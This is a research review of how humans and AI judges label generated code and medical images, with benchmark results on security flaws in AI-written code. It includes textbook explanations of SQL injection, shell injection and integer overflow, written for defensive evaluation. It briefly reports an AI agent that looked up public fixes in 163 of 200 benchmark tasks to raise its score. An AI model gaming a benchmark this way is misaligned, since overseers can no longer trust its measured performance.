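A single rating can combine realism with correctness. On the plausibility scale that Peng and colleagues used, a score of 5 meant that an image was both clinically plausible and indistinguishable from a real one. An image with perfect anatomy and a visible watermark could not score 5, even though cropping would remove the watermark. The watermark still matters because a classifier can learn from it. Removing watermarks and oversized borders from generated chest X-rays improved a pneumonia classifier's score from 0.64 to 0.79 on one set of real X-rays, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but made little difference on another set. Developers need separate labels for anatomical errors and for faults such as watermarks because the remedies differ.

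*Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis* uses a form that divides plausibility into anatomy, signs of disease, technical quality and geometry. As with the video checklist in *VisionReward*, this helps only if the scores stay separate.

*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) comes closest to separating realism from correctness. Two radiologists scored chest X-rays from 1 to 5 for realism and from −2 to +2 for how well they matched the stated clinical impression. The researchers also included real X-rays in 12 of the 96 sets without telling the radiologists. The scores for those X-rays show how radiologists rate images that are certainly possible. But both radiologists judged only 4 of the 92 distinct sets, which is far too few to measure how well they agree.

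Readers may still disagree when asked separate questions. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis*, the four readers agreed moderately on the type of lesion, with a kappa of 0.43 for real scans and 0.36 for generated ones. When they rated quality and whether the contrast agent behaved plausibly, kappa was close to zero, even for real scans. The paper concludes that such ratings are subjective. Another possible reason is that nearly all real scans deserve a 4 or a 5, and kappa can be low when scores vary so little, even if every reader accepts the scans.

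Clinicians also need a way to decline to answer. The radiologists in the CompDiff study could mark a match as "not assessable", for example when the clinical impression described a change since an earlier scan, which nobody can judge from one image. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis*, forcing a choice would have hidden a warning. When a reader answered "cannot determine" in the blind phase, the same reader later judged the clinical impact to be major in 65% of cases, compared with 24% otherwise.

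## Comparing two pieces of generated code

Researchers can often test generated code independently of human judgment, but they usually have no such test for whether a doctor was right to reject a generated scan. A computer can run two programs on the same inputs, count the instructions each executes, or search both for known security errors. Researchers can then compare the results with the human labels to see what labellers miss.

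Some judgements about code can't be checked in this way. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) separates preferences with a verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security, from those without one, such as conciseness. It puts efficiency in the second group, presumably because we can rarely prove that a program is as fast as it could be. But a computer can still measure which of two programs is faster.

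### Eighteen developers and three reference answers

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of short Python programs. In 660 pairs, one program passes a demanding set of tests and the other fails. In 352, both programs work but one executes fewer processor instructions. In 207, a static analyser reports a vulnerability in one program but not in the other. The remaining 145 pairs are labelled only by which one developers would rather use.

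The labellers were 18 software developers. Nearly all had more than two years of programming experience, and two thirds had a computer science degree. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. A verdict of a tie scored half a point.

| | Reference answer | Score | Undecided | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Tests | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | Instruction counts | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
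| Security | Static analyser | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

(The last column follows from the score and the share of undecided verdicts.)

Three developers judged each pair, spending an average of 7.8 minutes each, or about 23 minutes in total. Judging correctness took each developer 6.8 minutes, while judging efficiency or security took about 9. Liu and colleagues estimated the cost at $6.10 per pair, based on California's minimum wage.

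The developers' notes suggest why they did best on correctness. They could test a program by hand to see whether it worked, but judging speed or security required specialised knowledge. Even on correctness, they sometimes overlooked a detail. For example, all three developers missed that one request concerned only lower-case letters, and they chose the wrong program.

None of the developers reported low confidence in any category. On security, they reported high confidence in 80.8% of cases and very high confidence in the other 19.2%. They reported very high confidence less often on efficiency (11.3%), although they scored 15 points better there. Asking the developers how confident they were would not have revealed the problem with their security labels.

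### What the security score means

The developers chose the vulnerable program in only 7 of the 207 security pairs. They chose the secure program in 47 and called the other 153 (73.9%) equally secure. Each tie counts as half a point, so their score is (47 + 76.5)/207, or 59.7%, and most of the missing 40.3% comes from ties. Someone who called every pair a tie without reading the code would have scored 50%.

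When the developers did choose, they were right in 47 of 54 pairs, or 87%. With so few pairs, the true rate of correct choices could be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. They failed to notice a difference much more often than they preferred the wrong program. They presumably chose where the flaw was easiest to see, so they would probably have done worse on the other 153 pairs if made to choose.

At about 9 minutes per developer, the security pairs took roughly 93 hours of work. That is about two hours for each correct verdict.

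The majority vote may have hidden some flaws that individual developers noticed. If each developer independently saw a difference in one third of the pairs and called the rest ties, at least two of the three would see a difference in 7 of every 27 pairs, or 26%, which matches the share of pairs that were decided. But at least one would see a difference in 19 of 27, or 70%. The developers' answers probably overlapped more than this, because an obvious flaw is obvious to everyone. Still, if two developers see nothing and the third reports a specific flaw, the majority vote discards the most useful answer.

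Agreement did not guarantee a correct answer either. In one pair, both programs look up a running process by its number. Program A passes the whole command, including the user's input, to the operating system's shell. If someone types a command that deletes files instead of a number, the shell will run it. Program B starts the look-up tool directly, so the same input would not run as a command. All three developers preferred A. A filter that keeps only unanimous labels, like those used for images, would have kept this incorrect label.

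### What happens if labellers have to choose

Some AI developers don't let labellers call a tie, and others discard ties before training. Suppose labellers judge 100 security pairs as the CodePrefBench developers did, with about 23 verdicts for the secure program, 3 for the vulnerable one and 74 ties. The table shows three things that could happen to the ties. Only the starting proportions come from the experiment, and the rest is illustrative. The last column gives the gap in scores under the Bradley–Terry formula if all the pairs were alike.

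| Treatment of ties | Labels left | Favour secure program | Favour vulnerable program | Secure program's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 26 | 87% | 13% | 1.90 |
| Broken at random | 100 | 60% | 40% | 0.39 |
| Vulnerable program wins 70% | 100 | 45% | 55% | −0.20 |

If labellers guess at random when they see a tie, about 40 of the 100 labels favour the vulnerable program. Most labels still favour the secure one, so the signal is weak but correct, and a reward model could learn from it with enough labels. If the vulnerable program looks cleaner and wins 70% of the ties, about 55 labels favour it, and the reward model learns to prefer vulnerable code. This happens once the vulnerable program wins more than about 63% of the ties.

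Discarding ties gives the best-looking labels, but they cover only flaws that the labellers could see. Keeping ties, as in the extended formula used for video, is appropriate when two clips are equally pleasant, because a tie is then the right answer. With code, however, labellers may record a tie because they missed a vulnerability, which trains the reward model to treat the safe and unsafe programs as equally good.

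It is unclear whether labellers would break ties in favour of the secure program or the vulnerable one. The vulnerable program may be shorter and easier to read because it lacks protective code. But labellers may see an extra check as a sign of care, even if they don't know what it prevents.

An experiment with forced choices gives some idea of what sways people. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 93 participants, mostly master's students, two AI-written repairs for each of four real vulnerabilities. Both repairs passed the tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that both could fix the flaw. Participants gave security as a reason in 45% of their answers, ease of understanding in 36%, and handling of errors and unusual inputs in 31%. (An answer could give several reasons.)

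The participants also rated each repair on five-point scales. Their odds of choosing a repair rose about 2.5 times if they rated it a point higher than the other for how well they understood it, and about 2.1 times if they rated it a point higher for how strongly they believed it removed the vulnerability. Understanding a repair therefore counted for about as much as believing that it worked. But because both repairs worked, the experiment can't show how often people would choose a clear but unsafe repair over a safe one that is hard to follow.

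### How reliable the reference answers are

The programs labelled "secure" in CodePrefBench may still be vulnerable. Liu and colleagues started from 351 vulnerabilities that analysers had found in Python code. They asked GPT-4o to fix each one, ran the analysers again, and ended up with 207 pairs. An analyser may stop flagging the code because the vulnerability is gone or because the new code no longer matches its pattern. If the vulnerability remains, developers who called the pair a tie were right but lost half a point. Attacking both programs in each pair would have helped settle this, but the researchers do not report doing so.

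The analysers also determined which flaws were in the test. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that analysers are good at flagging dangerous code but often fail to detect missing checks. A missing check may also be harder for a person to notice, because there is no suspicious line to look at. The developers might therefore have scored even lower on a more representative set of flaws.

GPT-4o also rewrote the requests, because the originals described the insecure code. One asked for a SHA-1 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that is no longer considered safe. Given that request, an AI model judging the programs chose the one that used SHA-1 because it followed the request. Real users also ask for insecure code, and a labeller who prioritises following the request over security will favour the insecure program.

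In the correctness pairs, a person always wrote the correct program and an AI model always wrote the wrong one, so a judge who recognised the difference in style could have gained points without working out what either program did.

The developers were generalists, so their results show what a company might get from ordinary programmers rather than security specialists. They also saw short, self-contained programs. In a large project, a line's safety may depend on a check in another file, which a labeller shown only a fragment can't take into account.

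Liu and colleagues tested AI models from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models. Mistral Large 2 had the highest security score, 99.5%, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest correctness score, 68.9%, which was well below the developers' score. The security result was also easier to achieve than it sounds, because a model that knows which Python functions analysers treat as dangerous can find many of these flaws without understanding the program. *Themis* (2026) introduces a broader test of reward models that covers five criteria, including security, and eight programming languages.

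### Learning from revisions instead of labels

Because human labels were so expensive, Liu and colleagues also developed CodeFavor, a way to train a code-comparison model without them. The model receives a request, two programs and a criterion, and picks the program that better meets the criterion.

Its training pairs come from revisions. For 20,641 pairs, the researchers used recorded changes to real software and treated the later version as the better one. A large language model explained each change, discarded the 8% with no clear benefit, and rewrote each of the rest as a request with two programs. For another 41,595 pairs, a small model wrote a program and a larger one criticised and improved it.

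This assumes that the later version is better, which is reasonable for most changes but not safe for security. A programmer who adds a feature can also add a vulnerability, and the large model may not detect it.

The training had its greatest effect on how often models chose one piece of code over the other. Before training, the small model Gemma-2-9B was undecided on about 95% of the security pairs and scored 52.7% on them. Afterwards it scored 96.6%. On correctness, its score rose only from 52.4% to 57.0%, far below the developers' 84.9%. The trained models beat the developers' average of 73.2% over the three categories, but mainly because the developers had called so many security pairs ties.

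When the researchers left the criterion out of the question, accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% in one trained model and from 91.8% to 73.9% in another. This fits Coyne's argument that developers should not simply ask labellers which output is better. However, the test used models trained with criteria, and it would be useful to repeat it with people.

### What running the programs adds

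In BigCodeArena, people see what both programs do before they vote. Zhuo and colleagues give the example of a request for a web page that displays a picture gallery. Both models' code looks reasonable, and it is hard to tell which is better just by reading it. When the code runs, one program shows a working grid of sharp pictures and the other clearly falls short.

The platform shows the two results only when both are ready, so people don't favour the faster model. Users can click through the programs, type into them and edit the code. They then vote for either program, a tie or "both bad". A "both bad" option would have been useful in CodePrefBench, where calling two programs equally secure could mean that both seemed safe or that both seemed dangerous.

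Over five months in 2025, Zhuo and colleagues collected more than 14,000 conversations and kept 4,731 votes from those in which the user had made at least two requests and run the code. Two experienced programmers then rejudged 470 of these comparisons, with up to ten minutes for each. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time (kappa 0.61) and the other 86.0% (kappa 0.72). They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time (kappa 0.67), about as often as they agreed with the original voters. Many of the disagreements involved two programs that both ran but handled inputs or errors differently, so the verdict depended on what each person happened to try.

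Zhuo and colleagues tested whether 15 AI models predicted human votes more accurately when they received the programs' output, including screenshots, as well as the code. Accuracy rose for 13 models and fell for the other two, which were from the same family. GPT-4o, for example, went from 54.6% to 63.8%, where the possible answers were A, B and a tie. The gains were largest for diagrams and games and smaller for problem-solving tasks, where there is usually less to see. The study did not compare people who had run the code with people who had only read it.

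These gains show that people's votes depend on what appears on the screen. The gains aren't evidence that the votes were correct, because the models predicted votes rather than test results. Web pages made up 36% of the requests and games another 16%, so in many cases the result's appearance was a large part of what the user wanted.

Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which users interacted with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Thirty seconds is long enough to notice a button that doesn't work, but not to test the security of a login form. Voters could comment on correctness, efficiency, explanation, ease of maintenance and interface design, but security had no separate category.

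As with the customer look-up, running the two process look-up programs on ordinary input would not have exposed the flaw. A labeller who sees identical results has even less reason to suspect a difference than one who has only read the code.

### What experts prefer when both programs work

When two programs are equally correct, choosing between them is largely a matter of taste, and experts disagree a great deal. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of working Python programs. The programs in each pair differ in amount of commenting, division into smaller parts, readability, or complexity (how their time and memory use grows with the input). Security was not one of the qualities compared.

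The 73 labellers had a background in software engineering and a computer science degree. Before starting, they had to identify the difference in all eight pairs of a qualifying test. Each pair then received ratings from three labellers, on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B) with no middle option. Labellers rated about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds, compared with nearly eight minutes per pair in CodePrefBench.

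Two experts who rated the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. If both had picked numbers at random, the expected difference would have been 1.94.

| Difference between the programs | Average gap between two experts' ratings |
|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| Division into parts | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| Random ratings | 1.94 |

One expert's rating for commenting was almost no help in predicting another's. In one example with two programs that calculate Fibonacci numbers, one expert gave the heavily commented version a 5 and the other two gave it a 1.

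The ratings don't show whether the experts had firm but opposite tastes or no settled view, which Ghafouri and colleagues suspect is the case for many labels about taste. If each expert gave similar ratings when shown the same code again, a developer could train a model to suit individual programmers, but if the ratings changed, there would be little to learn from them.

The instructions told the experts how the programs differed, for example that one used minimal comments and the other extensive comments, so their disagreement did not come from overlooking a difference. On security, the CodePrefBench developers mostly agreed that there was no difference, because they had not noticed the one that existed. If agreement were the only measure, the labels about taste would have looked much worse than those about security.

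Complexity is partly a factual matter, because one program needs less time or memory than the other as the input grows. But an expert who knows this may still prefer the simpler program when the inputs are small. Stating the input size in the request might have removed some of the disagreement.

### How comments mislead

A comment is a note for human readers that the computer ignores when it runs the program. It may describe a check on user input that the code doesn't perform. Even a true comment can give false reassurance. In the Fibonacci example, a comment describes the longer version as handling incorrect input, meaning negative numbers, but both versions crash if the input is 0.

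Liu and colleagues tested how code comments affect two of the models they trained. Both models had learned from code without comments, and the benchmark normally removes comments too. When the researchers left the comments in, accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on security changed little.

Training on commented code didn't solve the problem. With comments in both the training and test code, one model's accuracy on correctness fell to 52.1%, but its accuracy on security hardly changed. The other model stayed about as accurate on correctness but fell from 91.8% to 79.2% on security. Comments made both models worse overall, but the mixed results make it hard to say why.

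Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to prefer faulty code with good-looking comments, especially comments written by a model. The design of the correctness pairs may have added to this effect. If the AI-written programs had more comments than the human-written ones, a judge that favored comments would often have chosen the wrong program.

None of the tests described here measured whether comments mislead people as often. People do take comments into account. In the experiment with security repairs, 29 of 372 explanations mentioned more or better comments as a reason for the choice. A direct test would show some labellers a faulty program with a reassuring comment and others the same program without the comment.

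Training on human approval can make wrong code more convincing, because it rewards code that persuades the labeller, even if the program does not work. Removing comments before labellers judge correctness or security prevents the comments from misleading them, but it also removes explanations that help them follow the code. Developers could instead ask one group of labellers to judge the code without comments and another to check whether the comments describe it accurately.

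## Security flaws in generated code and how they are confirmed

The two Python functions below are versions of the customer look-up described earlier. To see that only one is safe, a labeller has to consider input that no ordinary user would enter.

```python
def find_customer_a(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

def find_customer_b(db, name):
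    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

Function A inserts the user's text into the command it sends to the database. Function B sends a command with a question mark as a placeholder and passes the user's text separately as a parameter, so the database treats the text only as a name to search for.

| Text entered | Function A returns | Function B returns |
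|---|---|---|
| `Ada` | Ada's record | Ada's record |
| `Zed` (no such customer) | Nothing | Nothing |
| `' OR '1'='1` | Every customer's record | Nothing |

With the last input, the condition in A's command becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`. The part after OR is true for every row, so the database returns the whole table. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection because the command is written in a language called SQL.

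An ordinary test pairs an input with the result a user would want. A developer might test the name of an existing customer, a name that matches no customer and an empty name, and A and B give the same results for all three. A security test enters text meant to change the command and passes only if no records come back. The name O'Brien would also make A fail, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text too early. But that looks like a minor bug, and a developer who only adds code to catch the error will leave the vulnerability in place.

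### Flaws that no single snippet shows

Someone who knows about SQL injection can find the flaw in function A by reading one line, but other flaws depend on code in a different file. Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, once served its error log through a static route, a web address that returns a file directly. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, explains that the program's static routes skip the login check, so anyone on the network could read the log and any sensitive data in it.

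The line that sets up the route looks harmless. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a safe version of the feature only after 38 turns of reading, which included the login and static file code.

A program can also leak information while giving only correct answers. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a password check that an AI agent wrote for Django, a web framework. The check returns immediately if an account has no usable password. The secure version performs a dummy calculation in that case, so every reply takes about the same time. Without this calculation, an attacker can time the replies and learn which usernames exist.

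In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two coding agents build the same web application from prompts that specified the features but not the security settings. They then ran 33 attacks on the results and found that the scores depended mostly on the framework. The same few lines of code may therefore be safe in one framework and unsafe in another with different defaults.

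The flaw may even lie in software that the program installs. In an experiment described below, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) compared applications that used different packages for tasks such as hashing passwords. All 67 applications that used at least one package from a group that includes `bcrypt` had high-severity security warnings, with an average of 5.1 each. The 12 that used only alternatives such as `bcryptjs` had none. The warnings concern tools installed along with the packages, so a labeller reading the source would see only a slightly different package name.

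### Four kinds of reference answer

Researchers must determine whether a program is vulnerable before they can score anyone's labels. They use four main methods, often in combination.

| Method | What goes in | What a reported flaw establishes | Typical false alarms | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Source code and a set of rules | The code matches a dangerous pattern | Code that another check already protects | Missing checks and flaws without a rule |
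| Security tests | A running program and prepared attacks | This attack works on this program | Safe code that behaves differently from what the test expects | Attacks that nobody prepared |
| Formal proof | A formula for a dangerous condition | Some value meets the condition | Values that can't occur in practice | Flaws that nobody put into a formula |
| Expert audit | The code, its surroundings and its purpose | A specialist has a reason to think it unsafe | Flaws that exist only in theory | Whatever the specialist overlooks |

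Static analysis is practical for thousands of files and well suited to flaws like the one in function A. But it would probably raise a false alarm about A if another part of the program accepted only names from a fixed list. Andročec set aside 832 of 7,553 scanner findings as likely false alarms and did not confirm that the rest were exploitable. CodePrefBench's security labels also come from static analysers, so they contain the same kinds of errors.

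Security tests come closer to what an attacker does. In BaxBench, a model writes the server side of a web application, and the benchmark tests whether the application works and then attacks it. SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, uses flaws that programmers introduced into real open-source projects and later fixed. The researchers remove the affected feature, and an agent (an AI model that can read files, edit code and run programs) has to write it again from a description that doesn't mention the flaw.

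Zhao and colleagues check the tests by running them on three versions of each project. The version without the feature must fail both the ordinary tests and the security tests. The old, flawed version must pass the ordinary tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version must pass both. This confirms that the tests can detect the known flaw, but they may still reject a different, equally safe repair.

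Compagna (2026), in *Agent Security League*, found such a case in Jinja, a tool for building web pages. The security test required an error message containing "Spaces are not allowed". An agent's code correctly rejected the malicious input but failed the test because its message was worded differently. Compagna identified 21 tasks with similarly narrow requirements among the original 200 and left them out of the scores. Zhao and colleagues have since checked every security test by hand for the current version of the benchmark, which has 186 tasks.

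SusVibes tasks have an average of 67 ordinary tests but only 3.5 security tests, all of which target a known flaw. Passing the security tests is evidence that a program lacks that flaw, but the program may contain others.

An expert audit can check for flaws that no one has written a rule or an attack to detect, such as a customer being able to open another customer's invoice. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o repeatedly revise ten secure programs, producing 400 versions. They combined manual review with three static analysers and identified 387 distinct vulnerabilities in those versions. Even when prompted to improve security, GPT-4o introduced 38 vulnerabilities. Combining methods reduces the number of missed flaws, but each extra method can add false alarms.

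Formal proof replaces the search for suspicious code with a question about numbers. Consider this line of C, which reserves memory for n whole numbers of 4 bytes each:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

If the product is stored in 32 bits, it can reach only 4,294,967,295 before wrapping round to zero. When n is 1,073,741,825, the product should be 4,294,967,300, but it wraps round to 4. The program then reserves room for one number and writes more than a billion, overwriting other data in memory. A solver is a program that searches for such values of n. If it finds one, that value proves that the product can overflow under the stated assumptions.

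### The proofs in *Broken by Default*

In *Broken by Default* (April 2026), Blain and Noiseux applied this method to 3,500 programs. Seven models each answered 500 requests, 100 in each of five categories. An analyser called COBALT searched the programs for suspicious lines, turned some of them into formulas and passed these to the Z3 solver. COBALT flagged 55.8% of the programs overall, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

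The solver proved 1,055 flaws, so at most 30% of the programs contained a proven flaw. COBALT flagged the others because they matched a pattern, which is the same kind of evidence an ordinary static analyser provides.

The proofs also depend on how well the formulas describe a real computer. Blain and Noiseux assumed 32-bit arithmetic for the overflow check. On a typical 64-bit computer, C would calculate the product in the line above with 64 bits, so the same n would not overflow and the program would only request about 4.3 gigabytes of memory. The proof is correct, but the program would be vulnerable in this way only on some machines, and only if an attacker could choose n.

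To show that the flaws had practical effects, the researchers wrote short programs to trigger seven of them, and six worked. Four caused memory errors, one recovered a weakly protected password, and one used SQL injection to extract every record from a test database. The researchers chose these seven flaws themselves, so the result doesn't show what share of the 1,055 could be triggered.

Blain and Noiseux compared COBALT with other analysers on an earlier set of 250 programs, which five models had written for 50 requests. COBALT had proven flaws in 90 of them. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, detected none of the 90. Six analysers together, including CodeQL, missed 88. One analyser flagged the other two programs because they contained a risky text-handling function, but it did not detect the overflow.

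This comparison was bound to favour COBALT, because COBALT was used to choose the flaws on the list. Most of the discussion concerns overflow. Detecting overflow requires reasoning about the size of numbers, whereas CodeQL mainly traces where data comes from and goes. A list of SQL injections would suit CodeQL much better. It is also unclear why CodeQL missed the 22 Python programs among the 90, since Python's ordinary whole numbers don't overflow. The paper's counts imply that two of the other analysers flagged eight programs that COBALT did not, which could be false alarms or flaws that COBALT missed. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind COBALT, so an independent comparison would be useful.

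The researchers then asked each model for a security review of the programs it had written that were proven vulnerable. One request timed out. The models identified 70 of the remaining 89 programs as vulnerable (78.7%), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large.

However, every program in this test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged every program as vulnerable would have scored 100%. The choice of flaws probably also raised the scores, because an unchecked multiplication in a request for memory is a textbook error that fits on one line. The models might have done much worse on the Home Assistant route, where they would first have had to find the right file.

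The overall rate of 55.8% depends just as much on which categories were included. COBALT flagged 87% of the programs involving integer arithmetic, 67% of those involving memory allocation, 56% for input handling, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography. Without integer arithmetic and memory allocation, the average would have been 42%.

### Current flaw rates

The leading models' scores on SusVibes have risen since 2025. In the original study, the agent that most often produced working code used Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code worked for 57.0% of the tasks, but both worked and passed the security tests for only 11.8%. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports results from September 2026 for the security company Endor Labs. Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code for 87.2% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 37.4%. The figures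 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were 82.1% and 34.1%.

Fable 5.1's figures correspond to 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure and 89 (57%) still had the flaw. Haynes gives a compiler example in which a program must copy a list before recording its length. Reversing the steps lets an attacker write outside the list, but every ordinary test still passes.

These scores exclude solutions that an agent copied or remembered. The repairs are public, and in one earlier run, an agent looked up the answer in 163 of 200 tasks, which raised its secure score from 1.5% to 64%. The exclusion also changes the ranking, since Claude Opus 5 trails Fable 5.1 with 32.4% to 37.4% but would lead with 46.4% to 41.3% if remembered solutions counted. Detecting what a model remembers is a matter of judgement, so small differences between these scores mean little.

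*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports BaxBench results from October. Without a reminder about security, a model called directly produced 26 working applications out of 28 in FastAPI, a Python framework. Attacks succeeded on 9 of the 26 (35%). But only 23 of the 28 applications received a security verdict, so at least three of the 17 counted as secure had no verdict. Among the 23 with a verdict, 39% were insecure. With a reminder written to match the attacks, 23 of 27 working applications counted as secure.

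In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub for published code files with comments crediting an AI tool, and ran CodeQL on 7,117 of them. It reported a security weakness in 861 (12.1%). More than 90% of the files the search found credited ChatGPT. The code dates from February 2024 or earlier.

The researchers treated everything after the comment crediting an AI tool as AI-generated. In files with a weakness, the first weakness was typically 43 lines after the comment, so a person may have written some of the flawed code. And people who credit an AI tool may not be typical of those who use one.

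In Andročec's experiment, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each built 100 web applications twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements in the prompt and once without. Scanners reported an average of 16.8 possible problems per application. Adding the requirements reduced the average from about 20 to between 13 and 14, but roughly doubled the number of packages the applications declared. High-severity findings in the applications' own source code fell from 103 to 54, while warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344.

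| Code | Model and date | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Security tests | 57% of working solutions flawed |
| SusVibes | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Security tests | 58.5% of working solutions flawed |
| BaxBench in FastAPI | One model called directly, October 2026 | Attacks on the running application | 35% of working applications flawed |
| Public repositories | Mostly ChatGPT, collected February 2024 | CodeQL | Weakness reported in 12.1% of files |
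| 400 web applications | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 2026 | Several scanners | 16.8 unconfirmed findings per application |

People still quote a figure of about 40% for the share of AI-written code that has security flaws. It comes from a 2021 test of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, and is now only of historical interest.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table does not show that public code from 2024 is safer than the code Fable 5.1 writes. Every SusVibes task is one on which a human programmer once introduced a vulnerability, whereas the public files include plenty of code that has little to do with security. SusVibes also ran attacks, while CodeQL only scanned the files and would have missed many logical flaws.

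The unit of counting also differs. All 400 web applications had at least three findings, so if Andročec had counted applications with a finding, as Schreiber and Tippe counted files, the rate would have been 100%. Many of the findings were minor, such as a missing security setting, and 961 of the 6,721 were purely informational.

The choice of flaws to test for can greatly change the measured flaw rate, even with the same models and method. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports an October test of 18 models by Veracode, a security company. The code passed 83.7% of the tests for SQL injection but only 18% of those for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. The flaw rate would have been 16% if Veracode had tested only for SQL injection, and 82% if it had tested only for cross-site scripting.

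The number of security issues a reviewer reports sometimes depends largely on its instructions. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked an AI reviewer to list no more than five security issues in each of nine scripts. It listed 45, the maximum, so a limit of three would presumably have produced 27. The researchers concluded that every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities, but the combined list includes code that never runs, which an attacker cannot exploit.

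The effect of asking for secure code also depends on what researchers measure. Andročec's paragraph asking for secure code reduced scanner findings by about a third, mostly by correcting settings that a scanner can easily detect. In *Broken by Default*, an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow lowered the vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory errors hardly changed. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent which type of flaw to avoid, the share of tasks with working, secure code rose from 11.8% to 15.1%.

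Comparisons are more reliable within one benchmark, where the tasks and scoring rules are the same. The share of working SusVibes solutions that were also secure rose from 32.4% with Fable 5.0 to 42.9% with Fable 5.1. Part of that gain could be chance, because each agent attempted each task only once. Compagna estimates an uncertainty of two or three percentage points in the overall scores.

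## How well human reviewers find security flaws

Most people who label code read it and perhaps run it briefly, but do not attack it or use an analysis tool. Experiments on code review, where a programmer reads a colleague's changes before they go into a product, show how much such readers notice. Researchers plant a flaw in the changes and count how many reviewers report it.

### The steps of a security review

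Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, wrote code that lets employees buy extra days of holiday. The program charges the employee the number of days multiplied by 10 and by a figure that depends on seniority. But it accepts negative numbers. If the seniority figure is 3, an employee who buys −5 days is charged −150, so the employer pays the employee.

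A reviewer can find this flaw in five steps.

| Step | What the reviewer does | In the holiday program |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the input | Finds where data enters from outside | The employee chooses the number of days |
| Follow it | Traces where the data goes | It goes into the price calculation |
| Imagine a misuse | Thinks of input that no honest user would enter | −5 days |
| Check for a defence | Looks for code that would stop it | No line rejects negative numbers |
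| Judge the severity | Works out what an attacker would gain | Money from the employer |

Many reviewers miss security flaws because they are looking for something else. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested reviewers on code with a planted flaw that wrote a user's email address and password to an error log. One reviewer who missed it had been thinking about the code's structure and readability. Another looked for security problems but at first did not trace the password into the log.

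Imagining a misuse is much harder when the attack is not a famous one, as the holiday experiment shows below.

A reviewer checking for a defence has to notice when it is missing, often without seeing the rest of the program. Some reviewers assume the defence exists. One expected another part of the software to set up stronger password protection, and another expected someone else to do a separate security assessment.

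In *Understanding the how and the why* (Fulton, Votipka and colleagues, 2022), 14 student teams built controllers for a smart home and then attacked one another's programs. The teams mostly found missing permission checks while testing a related rule, rather than by looking for them. They found most programming mistakes by accident, with broad tests. Finding flaws that came from misunderstanding a security requirement usually took a test aimed at that misunderstanding. The attackers missed 19 of the 80 vulnerabilities present when the building phase ended, even though they could run the code and earned points for breaking it.

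A reviewer can also see the dangerous line and decide it is harmless. The second flaw in the 2022 experiment was that the code used MD5, an old method of scrambling passwords that attackers can now crack quickly. One reviewer noticed MD5 and thought it was a good choice. In the holiday experiment, three reviewers said they had noticed a flaw on their first reading but had not been confident it was a real problem.

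### Thirty developers and seven vulnerabilities

Braz and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment as evidence that manual security review is not very effective. The researchers who ran it hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These included SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a command. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

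Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between reviewers may come from how readily they report problems rather than how well they recognise them. If one reviewer reports ten problems, four of them real, and another reports three, two of them real, the first finds more flaws but is right less often. Finding flaws and avoiding false alarms both matter when a labeller compares two programs, because a false alarm about the safe program can cancel out a correct report about the unsafe one.

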